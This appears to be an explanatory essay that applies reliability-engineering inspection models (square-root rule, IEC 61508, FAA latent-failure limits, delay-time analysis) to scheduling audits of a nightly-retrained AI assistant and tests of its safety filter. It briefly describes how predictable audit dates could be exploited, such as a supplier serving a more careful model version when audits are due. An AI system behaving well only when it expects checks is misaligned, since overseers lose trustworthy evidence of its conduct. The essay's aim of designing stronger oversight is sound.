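The square-root rule assumes that every day of undetected harm is equally bad. This may be reasonable for an assistant that recommends slightly worse products. It is less plausible for a security hole, since more attackers will exploit it as they learn about it.

Suppose instead that the loss grows with the square of the undetected time D, as aD². A fault that starts at a random point in the interval then costs aT²/3 on average, and the daily cost becomes c/T + raT²/3. The best interval is

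T = ∛(3c/(2ra))

With an illustrative a of $500, a fault has cost $200,000 after 20 days, as in the original example. The best interval is about 23 days instead of 28, and the operator spends twice as much on audits as it loses to harm.

The five-day difference is minor, but choosing the wrong interval adds more to the total cost when harm accelerates, especially if the interval is too long. Doubling the best interval adds 67%, compared with 25% when harm is steady, while halving it adds 42%. An operator who suspects that harm accelerates but cannot measure how fast should therefore err on the side of auditing early.

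Keller's method also works for other loss curves, and Viscolani writes it out for a general curve. The method has a small bias because it uses the loss at the average delay instead of averaging the loss over all delays. For the squared loss, it uses aT²/4 instead of the correct aT²/3, so it recommends an interval of 25 days.

### Harm without an agreed price

Every formula so far requires a dollar figure for harm. On the least costly schedule, the nightly assistant is in a harmful state on about 7% of days. If the harm were dangerous medical advice, few people would accept that rate just because auditing more often would cost more than it saved.

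The alternative is to set a limit on the risk and choose the longest interval that stays within it. *Procedure to Establish Inspection Intervals of Regularly Maintained In-Service Units* (Mengert, Davin and Weinstock, 1996), written for the US railway regulator, presents a method that does not use costs. The user states the largest acceptable share of failed units and a level of confidence. Inspectors check the whole population once, count the failures and use a formula to set the next interval. The worked example is a building with 12,000 light bulbs. To be 95% confident that no more than 5% of them are out at any time, the maintenance staff shorten the interval from 12 months to 7.

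The method relies on a large population, ideally more than 100 units, and the assistant is a single unit. Its operator can still apply the basic idea by assuming a failure rate r. With an audit every T days, a fault is present about rT/2 of the time, so limiting that share to 1% means auditing every four days, at an average cost of $5,000 a day. Four days would also be the cheapest interval if an undetected fault caused $500,000 of harm a day. Anyone who sets a limit implicitly puts a price on harm in this way, and calculating that price lets them check whether they would defend it.

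Some harm becomes irreversible after a delay. For example, suppose customers' stolen data can be contained only within a week of a harmful change. With audits every 28 days, three quarters of harmful changes would go undetected for more than a week. To keep the chance of an irreversible loss below 1% a year, the operator would have to audit at least once every seven days and one hour. The price of an audit hardly affects this interval, which depends almost entirely on the one-week deadline.

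If a harmful change can do irreversible damage on its first day, no interval between audits of the live model is short enough. The operator would have to test each version before release, or limit what the assistant can do.

### Planning for the worst failure date

Keller also considered an owner who knows nothing about when the failure will come. His answer is a minimax schedule, which makes the largest possible expected cost as small as it can be. The total bill for a failure on a given day is the price of the checks up to that day plus the loss until the next one. If the bill were higher for some dates than for others, the owner could lower the maximum by shifting checks towards the expensive dates, so in the best schedule all dates are equally bad. Over a period of H days, this condition gives

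n(t) = ½√(k/(c(H − t)))

and a bill of √(ckH), whenever the failure happens.

For the nightly assistant over one year, the first audits come on days 52, 100 and 144, and the gaps shrink steadily to 12 days by the 11th audit. When a failure occurs late in the year, a dozen audits have already been paid for, so it has to be caught quickly to keep the total cost down. That total is about $270,000 whenever the failure occurs, whereas the 28-day schedule could cost about $400,000 if the failure came at the end of the year.

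This schedule is elegant but fits the assistant poorly. Its audits are furthest apart at the start, when a new kind of training is perhaps most likely to go wrong. It also covers only one failure, and an operator who rolls back and carries on can have several. *Inspection schedules* (2001) extends the minimax approach to inspections that take time or miss faults, and says it is often realistic to assume complete ignorance of the lifetime distribution. But even a year's record rules out some failure rates. A cautious operator could assume the highest failure rate that fits the record, one in 50 nights, and audit every 14 days.

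### Dates that people can predict

All of these schedules are designed for failures that do not depend on when the next check is due. But people under inspection may behave better as the date approaches. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, studied US nursing homes, which are inspected unannounced but at fairly regular intervals. The homes reduced their effort after an inspection and increased it as the next one drew near, and patient survival followed the same pattern. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that unpredictable timing could produce the same extra effort as 12% more inspections, with little loss of information about quality.

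Frequent checks can backfire if people learn the pattern. In *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018), researchers varied how often and how predictably inspectors visited markets where vendors were illegally selling hake. Vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often when visits were both frequent and predictable as under any other arrangement. In markets with predictable visits, freezing the fish, another evasive tactic, rose from 7.2% to 10% in the second half of the month.

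In economic models of inspection games, where the inspected party reacts to the schedule, the best timing depends on the inspector's purpose. Regular reviews work best if the inspector mainly wants information. If the aim is to keep someone working to prevent breakdowns, random checks with the same chance each day are often the cheapest.

If the assistant's audits came at random, with the same chance every day, a fault would last on average for the full mean interval T instead of half of it. The best mean interval would drop to 20 days, and the daily cost would rise by 41% to $2,000. If the operator instead draws each gap at random between 14 and 42 days, the cost rises by only about 4%.

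Whether random audit dates are worthwhile depends on whether anyone could exploit a predictable schedule. A harmful change that arises by accident in nightly training is no more likely just after an audit than just before one, so random dates would not help the operator. They could help if a development team holds back its riskiest updates until after an audit, or if a supplier serves a more careful version of the model in the week when its customer's audits are due.

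### The same rule for saving computer work

Computer engineers found the same square root in another problem. A long computation can crash, so the operator periodically saves its state as a checkpoint. Each save takes time, but longer gaps between saves mean more work to redo after a crash. Young showed in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) that the best interval is about √(2 × time per save × average time between failures). For an IBM computer that needed 15 seconds per save and ran an average of 14.72 hours between failures, this interval was 21 minutes.

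The time spent saving corresponds to the price of an audit, and the lost work corresponds to undetected harm. The main difference is that Young assumed the operator notices a crash at once. He also assumed a constant failure rate, though he admitted that real failures often cluster because people wrongly believe they have fixed the cause. The same could easily happen with the nightly assistant, because rolling it back removes the harmful weights but leaves the faulty data or reward in place, and the next night's training may bring the fault back.

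According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), people have used Young's rule for fifty years. AI developers now apply it to training runs. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), which describes the trillion-parameter language model Ling-1T, derives the same formula and reports saving a checkpoint every 48 minutes. That interval would be optimal if, for instance, there was one failure a day and each save took 48 seconds.

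*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) has data for checking the theory against practice. It describes training a language model on 504 graphics processors, with an average of 56.2 hours between failures. The 23 runs that ended abnormally lost a mean of 0.98 hours of work. In one phase of training the team saved every 2.2 hours, so the half-interval assumption predicts a loss of 1.1 hours, close to the observed mean. In two phases the interval was about three times the best one. By the formula, this raises the total time lost by two thirds, but that total was so small that the mistake wasted only about 1% of the training time.

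Silent errors complicate checkpointing, because the latest checkpoint may already contain the fault. In *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) studied supercomputers in which an error corrupts data and shows up only later. They found that Young's interval is still best if the operator can keep every checkpoint, because the delay before detection adds the same lost time to each error however often the computer saves.

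When a machine can keep only a few checkpoints, limiting the risk of losing every sound copy can require a longer interval between saves than the one that wastes the least time. In one of their scenarios, the machine suffers an error every 8.76 hours on average, takes ten minutes to save and keeps three checkpoints. Saving about every 100 minutes wastes the least time, and the chance of losing every sound copy during a ten-day job is 1 in 2,617. When saving becomes ten times faster, the interval that wastes the least time falls below 35 minutes. The three checkpoints then cover less than two hours, and the chance of losing every sound copy rises to 1 in 2. To reduce that chance to 1 in 10,000, the operator has to save only every 111 minutes, which raises the wasted time from under 10% to 15%.

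An AI operator can make the same mistake with rollback. If it audits every 28 days but keeps only the last 14 nightly checkpoints, a failed audit will leave it with no sound version about half the time. Aupy and colleagues solve this by verifying the state immediately before saving it, so a known good copy always exists. For the assistant, this means keeping the version that passed the last audit until another passes.

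The operator can also use a binary search to find the last good checkpoint. The operator audits the version from the middle of the period, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on. For 28 nights this takes about five audits, or $100,000 at the illustrative price. The search is worthwhile only if it recovers sound nights of learning, about 14 on average, that are worth more than the audits cost.

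### Renewal dates for a mammography model

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, come closest to applying this kind of calculation to a deployed AI model. They consider a company that buys insurance against the errors of a mammogram-reading model. The insurer sets the premium at the start of the contract. The model then drifts and makes errors more often, until the company pays to renew the contract and retrain the model, which restores its original quality.

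Risk here means the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes. Let e(t) be the daily cost of the extra risk that has built up by time t, and C the cost of a renewal. The average cost per day is the sum of C and the accumulated extra cost, divided by the length of the contract. If e(t) grows linearly with slope s, renewing every √(2C/s) days minimizes this average.

This is the 1963 trade-off in another form. On day t after a clean audit, the probability that the nightly assistant is harmful is about rt, so its expected harm that day is about krt. Replacing s with kr gives the square-root rule for audits.

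In the case study, Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki compute when to renew a model whose ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue decays at 10% or 60% a year. A renewal costs 5% of the initial tail risk, which is about $1.1 million for a screening service with 50,000 examinations a year and $0.5 million for a diagnostic service with 6,000.

| Service | Slow drift (10% a year) | Fast drift (60% a year) |
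|---|---|---|
| Screening | 25.4 months | 11.5 months |
| Diagnostic | 32.0 months | 25.4 months |

Under the square-root rule, drift that is six times faster would shorten the interval by a factor of about 2.4. The screening interval shrinks by close to that factor, but the diagnostic interval shrinks by only a fifth, so the extra risk in the diagnostic case evidently does not grow linearly.

The company can also adjust the threshold at which the model flags an image, without retraining. In the diagnostic service, this extends the best renewal time to 46.5 months under slow drift. Under fast drift, the extra risk never grows enough to justify the price of a renewal. In screening, adjusting the threshold makes almost no difference. Only retraining brings the risk back to its original level.

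These dates depend on assumptions that suit a mammography model better than a chatbot. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki chose the two drift rates themselves rather than measuring them on a deployed model. They consider a model that makes a yes-or-no decision and leave generative AI to future work. Their costs come from malpractice records and similar sources, which have no counterpart for most of what an assistant does. Most importantly, they assume that performance declines smoothly and predictably and that the environment does not change abruptly during a contract.

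Nobody inspects the model between renewals, so the schedule is more like replacing a part at a fixed age than auditing it. A hospital that relied only on the 25-month date would retrain a model even if it still worked well. If a model failed suddenly in its first week, the hospital would keep using it for another two years.

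## Testing safeguards that can fail unnoticed

The schedules so far assume that a harmful change costs money from its first day, but some AI failures cost nothing at first. Developers train assistants to refuse dangerous requests, and many operators add a content filter, a separate program (often a second model) that reads requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. If the filter stops working on Monday and the first dangerous request comes on Friday, four days pass without harm or any sign that something is wrong.

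### Harm that needs a second event

Like the broken fire detector, a broken filter does harm only in combination with a second event, such as a fire or a dangerous request. Engineers call that event a demand, because it calls on the safeguard. If the demand comes while the safeguard is out of order, they call the combination a multiple failure. The broken detector matters only if a fire starts after it fails and before the next test finds the fault.

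NAVAIR's manual gives ejection seats as another example. Under its rules, engineers use failure-finding tests only for hidden functions such as these. They must take some action if the multiple failure could kill or seriously injure someone.

### The share of time without protection

Suppose a safeguard works after every test, fails at a constant rate r, and goes T days between tests. At time t after a test, the chance that it has failed is 1 − e^(−rt), which is close to rt if failures are rare. This chance climbs from zero just after one test to about rT just before the next, so its average is half of rT:

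U = (1/T) ∫ (1 − e^(−rt)) dt ≈ rT/2

The integral runs from 0 to T. U is the unavailability, the share of time the protective function is out of order. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand also interpret U as the probability that the safeguard fails to respond when a demand comes. The two quantities are equal only if demands arrive regardless of the safeguard's condition, a safe assumption for fires.

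One of their examples is a component that fails twice per million hours and is tested once a year. Its unavailability is just under 1%, and it would pass about 56 yearly tests, on average, before failing one. Operators of a plant with 25 such components would find a failure about every two years and could gradually check their estimate of the failure rate. An operator with one AI filter can't do this.

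Suppose the nightly assistant's filter fails silently once in 200 days on average, and the operator tests it every 28 days. Its unavailability, the fraction of time it isn't working, is 28/(2 × 200), or 7%.

### How often a demand meets a dead safeguard

If demands arrive at a rate of d a day, the rate of multiple failures is the unavailability times the demand rate:

multiple failures per day ≈ U × d ≈ rTd/2

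With one dangerous request every 50 days, the rate of unprotected requests is 0.07/50 per day, or about one every two years. Testing twice as often would halve the rate.

NAVAIR uses a similar equation, in which the probability of a multiple failure is the probability of the hidden failure times that of the additional failure or event. Each probability is calculated as P = 1 − e^(−t/MTBF), where MTBF is the mean time between failures and t is the time between tests. For the filter, the chance of a hidden failure within 28 days is 13.1% and the chance of a dangerous request is 42.9%, so the probability of a multiple failure is 5.6%.

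That figure is too high because it includes cases where the filter blocked the request before failing later in the interval. Counting only requests that come after the failure gives about 3.1% per interval. For rare events, NAVAIR's equation overstates the risk by a factor of about two, which errs on the side of safety.

To find a test interval, an engineer sets an acceptable probability of a multiple failure over some period, then tries values of t in the equation until the result meets it. Suppose the assistant's operator accepts a 10% chance in a year. The operator would then have to test every three days under NAVAIR's equation, but could wait almost six days between tests under the formula with rT/2.

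In *Optimum Inspection Policies for a Standby Unit*, Nakagawa (1980) calculated both the cheapest inspection interval and a risk limit for a hospital's standby generator. In his example, there are six power cuts a year on average, a check costs $3, and a repair costs $30. For a generator that lasts 2,000 hours on average, the cheapest interval is 439 hours if a generator failure during a power cut costs $150, and 330 hours if it costs $350.

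Those prices are hard to believe for a hospital, so the risk limit is probably more useful there. The hospital picks the highest acceptable chance that the generator is dead when the power goes out, then finds the longest interval between checks that keeps the chance within that limit. If the failure rate r is constant and power cuts are rare, that interval is twice the accepted chance divided by r. To keep the chance at 1%, a generator that lasts 2,000 hours on average needs a check about every 40 hours.

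### The process-industry formula

Chemical and oil companies often follow IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. In a typical case, one control system fills a storage tank, and a separate system shuts a valve if the level gets too high. The shutdown system is needed only if the control system fails, so a fault in it could otherwise go unnoticed. Engineers therefore run a failure-finding test, which they call a proof test, on it at regular intervals.

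The standard's measure is the average probability of failure on demand, which is the unavailability under another name. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, derive it by splitting dangerous failures into those that only a proof test reveals and those that the system's own diagnostics report. For a single safeguard it comes to

U = r₁(T/2 + m) + r₂M

Here r₁ is the rate of unreported failures, m is the time needed to repair one after the test, r₂ is the rate of self-reported failures, and M is the time needed to restore the system after one. A failure is "dangerous" if the protection is lost. A filter that starts blocking harmless requests has also failed, but users will complain.

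If every filter failure is silent and a repair takes a day, unavailability rises slightly, from 7% to 7.5%. If diagnostics report half of the failures immediately, it drops to 4%. Almost all of that 4% comes from the failures that stay silent, so reporting a failure immediately reduces unavailability here nearly as much as preventing it.

Slow repairs can add substantially to the time a safeguard is unavailable. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a safety valve in an undersea well, which is tested every six months and takes a month to repair because the company has to hire a rig. Hidden failures make the valve unavailable 1.8% of the time, and repairs add another 0.6%. The company can eliminate that 0.6% by stopping production during repairs. An AI operator can likewise take the assistant offline until the filter works again, or shorten the repair to minutes by rolling the filter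 back.

### When the test itself removes the protection

If a test took no time and cost nothing, the best interval between tests would be zero. Argonne National Laboratory's *Unavailability Modeling and Analysis of Redundant Safety Systems* (1979) derives this result for nuclear safety systems and calls it unrealistic because it ignores the time a system is out of service during tests.

Suppose each test disables the safeguard for a time s. Tests then take away a share s/T of the protection, and the total is

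U = rT/2 + s/T

This has the same form as the daily cost of audits, with the test time s in place of the audit's price and lost protection in place of money. The square-root rule therefore gives the best interval as

T = √(2s/r)

and the lowest unavailability is √(2sr).

*Optimum Test Intervals for Online Testing* (Lofgren, Varcolik and Vesely, 1981) tabulated the rule for the US nuclear regulator. If a component fails on average once in 10,000 hours and each test takes it out of service for ten hours, testing it every 447 hours minimizes its unavailability. Any interval from 287 to 697 hours keeps unavailability within 10% of that minimum.

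If testing took the assistant's filter offline for an hour each time, the best interval would be about four days, with an unavailability of 2%. Lofgren and colleagues add that if staff can usually switch a component back on during a test, s should be multiplied by the chance that they fail to. With software, the operator can test a copy of the filter while the original keeps working. This brings s close to zero and leaves the price of the test as the only reason not to test more often. But a test on a copy can't reveal that someone has disconnected the original.

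Tests can also cause failures. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on nuclear safety list several ways, including taking the wrong component out of service and making mistakes when returning a component to service. Argonne's analysis of a backup water supply for a nuclear plant found that failures connected with tests and real demands contributed considerably to the system's unavailability. According to *Nuclear plant reliability analysis*, frequent testing can wear out a standby system. Software does not wear out, but an engineer might switch off the filter to test the model's own refusals and then forget to switch it back on.

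*Human error considerations in determining the optimum test interval* treats accidentally leaving a safeguard disabled after a test as a separate source of unavailability. If each test has a probability q of leaving the safeguard disabled until the next test, these errors add about q to the unavailability, however often the tests take place. With a 1% chance of error, no schedule can bring the unavailability below 1%. Turning the filter back on automatically after each test would then help more than any change to the schedule.

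### The limit in aviation law

Since 26 September 2024, US aviation law has limited hidden failures directly. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) introduced the limits by amending 14 CFR 25.1309, the regulation on systems in large aircraft. Before then, the rules allowed the agency to certify an aircraft with a hidden failure that could contribute to a catastrophe if one more failure occurred. Manufacturers scheduled inspections for such faults as industry practice, but no regulation required them to.

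Under the regulation, a latent failure is "significant" if it would produce a hazardous or catastrophic condition when combined with one or more specific failures or events. Paragraph (b)(4) requires manufacturers to eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical and otherwise to minimize how long they last. Neither requirement applies if the system would meet its safety targets even with the latent failure present.

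Paragraph (b)(5) is stricter and covers catastrophes that need only two failures, where either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer has to show that

- adding more fault tolerance is impractical;
- once any single latent failure has occurred, the remaining average probability of catastrophe from all subsequent active failures is "remote";
- the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with each active failure add up to no more than 1/1000.

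The regulation defines "remote" in words, as a failure not expected in the life of each aircraft but possible several times across all aircraft of the type. The FAA's compliance guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, gives the usual figure of about one in 100,000 per flight hour or less. Any catastrophic condition must also be "extremely improbable", about one in a billion per flight hour or less. If a latent failure has a probability of 1/1000, a second failure that would combine with it to cause a catastrophe must therefore occur no more than about once in a million flight hours.

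The FAA's 2022 proposal applied the 1/1000 limit to every significant latent failure that could not practically be eliminated. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply even if an accident would require three, four or five failures at once. The FAA moved the general limit into the guidance and kept it as law only for cases involving two failures.

Under the guidance, a manufacturer can meet the general limit by keeping the failure rate times the exposure time below 1/1000. Exposure time runs from when the part was last known to work until it is next known to work. So a part that fails once in a million hours needs a check at least every 1,000 hours. The product is rT, the chance that the part fails by the end of the interval, so the average unavailability is half as large.

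Paragraph (e) requires the manufacturer to establish "certification maintenance requirements" where they are needed and to list them among the aircraft's airworthiness limitations. These are scheduled tasks fixed when the design is certified. The FAA's *Draft AC 25-19B* describes one acceptable way to select and manage them. Airbus asked the agency to write that these tasks "detect" failures instead of "prevent" them, since a check finds a fault that already exists. The FAA declined, because finding the latent failure is meant to prevent the catastrophe that would follow.

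Even so, in its guidance the agency calls periodic checks "undesirable" where practical and reliable monitoring could report the failure instead.

The filter in the example would fall far short of this standard. At one failure in 200 days, the operator would have to test it at least every 4 hours and 48 minutes to keep rT below 1/1000, which would be practical only if the test were automated. To keep the 28-day interval, the operator would need a filter that fails no more than once in about 77 years.

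Aircraft makers can also make the second failure rarer by fitting a better part, but AI operators have much less control over how often people make dangerous requests. One request every 50 days is about 80 times more frequent than the upper figure for "remote", so even if a filter met the 1/1000 limit, dangerous requests would coincide with a failed filter far more often than would be acceptable for an aircraft.

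### A thousand dangerous requests a day

A popular assistant could easily receive far more. If it received 1,000 dangerous requests a day, for example, a filter failure lasting an average of 14 days would leave about 14,000 unfiltered. Spread over the 200 days between failures, that is 70 a day, which agrees with U × d. But this average doesn't show that the filter works fully for months and then not at all for about two weeks.

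This filter is needed all day, unlike a fire detector, which is rarely needed. The first unprotected request comes about a minute and a half after the filter fails, so nearly every failure does harm, and harmful episodes occur once in 200 days whatever the test interval. Testing can only shorten them. Under IEC 61508, engineers use the probability of failure on demand for low-demand safeguards, those with less than one demand a year. For busier ones they use the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour, which is one in 4,800 hours for the filter. *Calculation of PFH*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, covers this measure. Even the quiet assistant receives seven dangerous requests a year, too many for the low-demand category.

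When requests that need blocking are frequent, the cost model for steady harm applies again. If a failed filter lets through 1,000 of them a day and each does $10 of damage, the failure costs $10,000 a day, and with tests at $20,000 each the cheapest interval is again 28 days. One request every 50 days that does $500,000 of damage gives the same average daily cost and therefore the same interval. The operator might reasonably treat the two cases differently, because in the second a single request does $500,000 of damage and the filter's daily operation gives no evidence of whether it still works.

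A busy filter that normally blocks 1,000 requests a day blocks about 20 every half hour, so a half hour with no blocks is almost impossible by chance. An operator who watches that count can catch a complete failure after about 20 unprotected requests instead of 14,000.

Partial failures are harder to detect. If the filter stops recognizing one kind of request that makes up 1% of those it blocks, it will block ten fewer a day, while chance alone moves the daily count by about 32. The drop would take about 90 days to stand out even if the average number of dangerous requests stayed constant, and in practice it varies. The rarest requests may also be the most dangerous, such as those for help with a biological weapon. The filter is a standby device for these requests, so the operator has to send test requests to check that it still works.

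The unavailability formula treats a safeguard as either working or completely failed, but even a working filter misses some requests. If it misses 2% of dangerous requests, 20 a day get through. More frequent testing reduces only the average of 70 a day that get through because of complete failures, so it would soon bring less benefit than a better filter.

Unlike a dead smoke detector, which does not make a fire more likely, a failed filter may also attract more dangerous requests, because people who discover the failure may tell others. In that case U × d understates the harm, and the operator should test more often than the formula suggests.

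### Two safeguards with the same fault

Operators often rely on a second safeguard to cover for the first. Suppose the model's trained refusals and the filter each fail once in 200 days on average, independently, and operators test both at the same time every 28 days. The chance that both have failed by time t after the tests is about (rt)², where r is the failure rate of each. Averaged over the interval T between tests, that chance is (rT)²/3, or 0.65%, about a tenth of the 7% for one safeguard. Multiplying 7% by 7% would give 0.49%, which is too low because the chance of having failed peaks for both safeguards at the same time, just before the tests.

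Sometimes a single event disables both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In a factory it could be a flood or a technician who miscalibrates two sensors in the same way. The standard method is the beta factor, where β is the share of each safeguard's failures that hit both together. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) sets out the standard's full formulas. Without repair times and self-reported failures, the one for two safeguards becomes

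U = ((1 − β)rT)²/3 + βrT/2

The last term treats common causes as one extra component that can disable everything. For the assistant, the result depends heavily on β:

| Share of failures common to both (β) | Time with neither safeguard working |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65% |
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 3.7% |
| 100% | 7% |

Common causes matter even more when the components are reliable. In an example by Lundteigen and Rausand, a system needs two of its three sensors to work, each sensor fails on average once in a million hours, and engineers test them yearly. If 10% of sensor failures have a common cause (β = 10%), common causes account for about 87% of the unavailability. More frequent testing raises that share, because halving the test interval T cuts the unavailability from independent failures to a quarter but the unavailability from common causes only to a half.

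AI safeguards can fail together in many ways. If an operator builds the filter by fine-tuning a copy of the assistant's own model, a request in a language or code that the original model handles badly could get past both the assistant and the filter. If the operator trains both on the same nightly data, one batch that presents dangerous answers as good ones can damage both in one night. The people who decide what counts as dangerous may also overlook the same topic for both.

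A filter from another company removes some of these causes, but probably not all of them, given the bias that Facchini found in all five providers' models. An operator can't easily measure β from its own records. If β is 10%, the assistant would have a common failure about once every five and a half years.

The FAA handles this uncertainty by requiring the manufacturer to show that failures are independent. Its guidance treats failures not shown to be independent as a single failure, and under 25.1309 no single failure may cause a catastrophe. An AI operator that adopted this rule would treat refusals and a filter built on the same model as one safeguard, with an unavailability of 7%, until it had evidence that they fail independently.

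Updating the two safeguards on different nights, with different data, would remove one common cause of failure. When one safeguard needs repair, the other should stay on. Lundteigen and Rausand compare this with switching off both, for a pair of devices that are tested yearly and take a month to repair. Switching off both during a repair leaves the plant unprotected 0.15% of the time, about 40 times as much as keeping the working device on.

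The operator can also stagger the tests, still checking each safeguard every 28 days but starting with the refusals on day 0 and the filter on day 14. If a failed test of one safeguard prompts an immediate check of the other, a failure common to both lasts 7 days on average instead of 14. With β at 10%, staggering cuts the share of time with neither safeguard working from 1.2% to about 0.7%.

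## Warning time before a failure

Testing the assistant's filter can reveal a failure only after it has happened. If a fault shows signs before it does harm, inspectors can prevent the failure by looking often enough. How often they must look depends on the warning interval, which is the time from the first detectable sign to the functional failure.

### How fast a failure develops

Suppose a factory has two kinds of bearing. One of the first kind starts to fail about once a month, and one of the second kind about once in ten years. Both vibrate noticeably for six weeks before they seize. Both kinds need a check at least every six weeks, even though the second kind rarely fails, because a yearly check would fall within the six weeks of vibration only about one time in nine.

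NAVAIR makes this a general principle. The way a failure progresses once it has begun decides whether inspection can work, and the frequency of failures does not. Even failures that start at random can have a consistent warning interval. The manual's formula is

I = PF/n

where I is the inspection interval, PF is the warning interval and n is the number of inspections that fit into it. If n is 1, the only inspection may fall on the last day before the failure. If n is 2, the first inspection always comes in the first half of the warning interval, which leaves at least the other half for repairs and a second chance to find a sign that the first inspection missed.

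This formula does not include the failure rate, which was central to the square-root rule for failures that have already happened. The aim here is to prevent the failure, and inspections must be as frequent for a rare failure as for a common one. The failure rate matters again when the operator asks whether the inspections are worth their cost.

According to the trade site Reliabilityweb, maintenance planners usually set the inspection interval at half the warning interval. The site gives an example where half is too long. Twelve bolts hold a structure together, and if any four fail, it may collapse and kill someone. The collapse would come two years after the first bolt starts to loosen. Because the consequences are severe and an inspector may overlook a loose bolt, the site calculates that five inspections are needed in those two years, or one about every five months. Accepting ten times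 the risk would lengthen the interval only to six months.

Reliabilityweb also lists conditions for using this kind of inspection: the sign must be clear, the warning interval must be reasonably consistent, inspecting more often than once per warning interval must be practical, and the time left after an inspection must be long enough to act. The last condition could easily rule out a slow audit. If an AI model shows signs for seven days before it fails and the auditors need five days to reach a verdict, they have to start a new audit at least every two days.

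### Short and uneven warnings

Two parts of the same type rarely have the same warning interval. In its manual, NAVAIR describes three parts with intervals of 700, 920 and 650 hours, which it considers consistent enough for a single schedule. If a failure could kill someone, NAVAIR tells engineers to use the shortest interval in the range. With two inspections per warning interval, that means one every 325 hours. Most parts then get more inspections than they need, because the schedule is set to protect the one that fails fastest.

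The warning interval also depends on which sign of wear inspectors look for. A worn part loses material, vibrates and heats up, and these signs may become detectable at different times. Acting on the first detectable sign allows the longest time between inspections. Waiting for a later sign keeps the part in service longer but requires more frequent inspections.

Wang's *Delay Time Modelling* illustrates this with a car exhaust. If a support bracket rusts through, the driver gets almost no warning before the exhaust drops, because drivers do not normally look under the car. A mechanic looking there could have seen the rust weeks or months earlier. If the exhaust drops because its bolts worked loose, the driver may notice vibration for days or weeks beforehand. The length of the warning therefore depends on the fault, the inspection method and perhaps the inspector.

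If the warning interval is too short to be practical, or engineers can't establish a lower limit for it, NAVAIR advises them first to look for a sign that appears earlier. They can also fit sensors that check the part continuously. If neither works, they should consider another type of task, such as replacing the part at a fixed age. When no maintenance task reduces the risk enough, the manual's remaining options are to redesign the part, restrict its use or change procedures.

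Engineers can measure an unknown warning interval by running parts until they fail, but when the failure is dangerous, NAVAIR allows this only in a laboratory. Similarly, an AI operator that finds an early sign of trouble could keep training a copy of its model offline on the same kind of data and count the updates until the copy becomes harmful.

The count would be in updates, so the warning time in days depends on how often the operator releases a version. A sign that appears seven versions before the failure gives a week's warning with nightly releases, but only 35 hours at Cursor's fastest pace of one version every five hours.

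### Cracks in aircraft

Aircraft engineers apply the same rule to metal fatigue. Every flight loads and unloads the structure, and a small crack grows a little each time until the remaining metal can no longer carry the load. In an approach called damage tolerance, engineers assume that such cracks exist and make sure that inspectors find them in time. They calculate how many flights it takes a crack to grow from the smallest detectable size to the critical size at which the part could break. They then divide this number by a safety factor, often 2 or more, to get the inspection interval.

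The calculation is possible because crack growth follows a fairly regular law. For many metals, the growth per flight is roughly proportional to a power of the stress and of the crack's length a. With a typical exponent of 3 for the stress,

growth per flight = k × a^(3/2)

where k depends on the metal and on the cube of the stress. Adding up the flights between the detectable size a₁ and the critical size a₂ gives

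N = (2/k) × (1/√a₁ − 1/√a₂)

In an invented example, a part breaks when a crack in it reaches 25 mm. The smallest crack the naked eye can detect is about 2.5 mm long. If the crack takes 1,000 flights to grow from 2.5 mm to 25 mm, a safety factor of 2 gives a visual inspection every 500 flights. The crack is still under 6 mm long after the first 500 flights and grows more than 19 mm in the next 500.

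Where access is excellent, ultrasound can detect cracks of about 0.5 mm, which extends the warning to about 2,800 flights and the inspection interval to 1,400. But where access is difficult, the smallest crack it can detect is about 4 mm, so it gives less warning there than the naked eye does on an open surface. The warning also shrinks by a quarter if pilots fly the aircraft hard enough to raise the stress by 10%, because the crack then grows a third faster.

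Cracks differ in starting size and growth rate, so engineers may simulate many of them and choose an interval short enough for nearly all. They can also revise the interval as inspection results come in. *Optimizing Inspection Intervals Through Risk Evaluation in Aircraft Structures* (Ferrari, Ocampo and colleagues, 2025) describes such an analysis for the Swiss Air Force's F/A-18 fighters. The analysis used data from earlier inspections to adjust the intervals while keeping the risk acceptable.

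Engineers can predict how a crack will grow in a wing by measuring k in a sample of the metal. Nobody has a comparable growth law for misbehaviour in AI models, so an operator who sees a small change in behaviour can't yet calculate how much more training would make it dangerous.

### The delay-time model

Damage tolerance mostly deals with cracks whose growth engineers can predict. In the 1970s, the British researcher A. H. Christer developed a more general model in which the warning time, which he called the delay time, varies at random. Christer and Waller published the basic formulas in 1984 and applied them to a canning plant. Christer and Wang later extended the model to inspections that miss faults and to systems whose faults become more frequent with age.

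A fault starts at a random moment, remains detectable for a random time and then causes a breakdown. Unlike in the 1963 model, people notice the breakdown immediately. Wang considers this more realistic for most machinery, though he accepts the older model for equipment such as fire extinguishers. In the simplest version, inspectors find every fault present and have it repaired before it can cause a breakdown.

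Suppose inspections take place every T days and a fault starts x days before the next one. The fault causes a breakdown first if its warning time is shorter than x. Let F(x) be the probability of this. Since x is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T, the share of faults that break down before the next inspection is the average of F:

b(T) = (1/T) ∫ F(x) dx

The integral runs from 0 to T. If warning times follow the exponential distribution with mean m, F(x) is 1 − e^(−x/m), and the formula becomes

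b(T) = 1 − (1 − e^(−T/m)) / (T/m)

Redmond (1997) derives this result in *Delay Time Analysis in Maintenance* and notes that it does not depend on how often faults start. For an average warning of seven days, the table compares this result with the case where every fault gives exactly seven days' warning.

| Days between inspections | Share that fails first, if every warning lasts exactly 7 days | Share that fails first, if warnings vary around a mean of 7 days |
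|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 7% |
| 2.3 | 0% | 15% |
| 3.5 | 0% | 21% |
| 7 | 0% | 37% |
| 14 | 50% | 57% |
| 28 | 75% | 75% |

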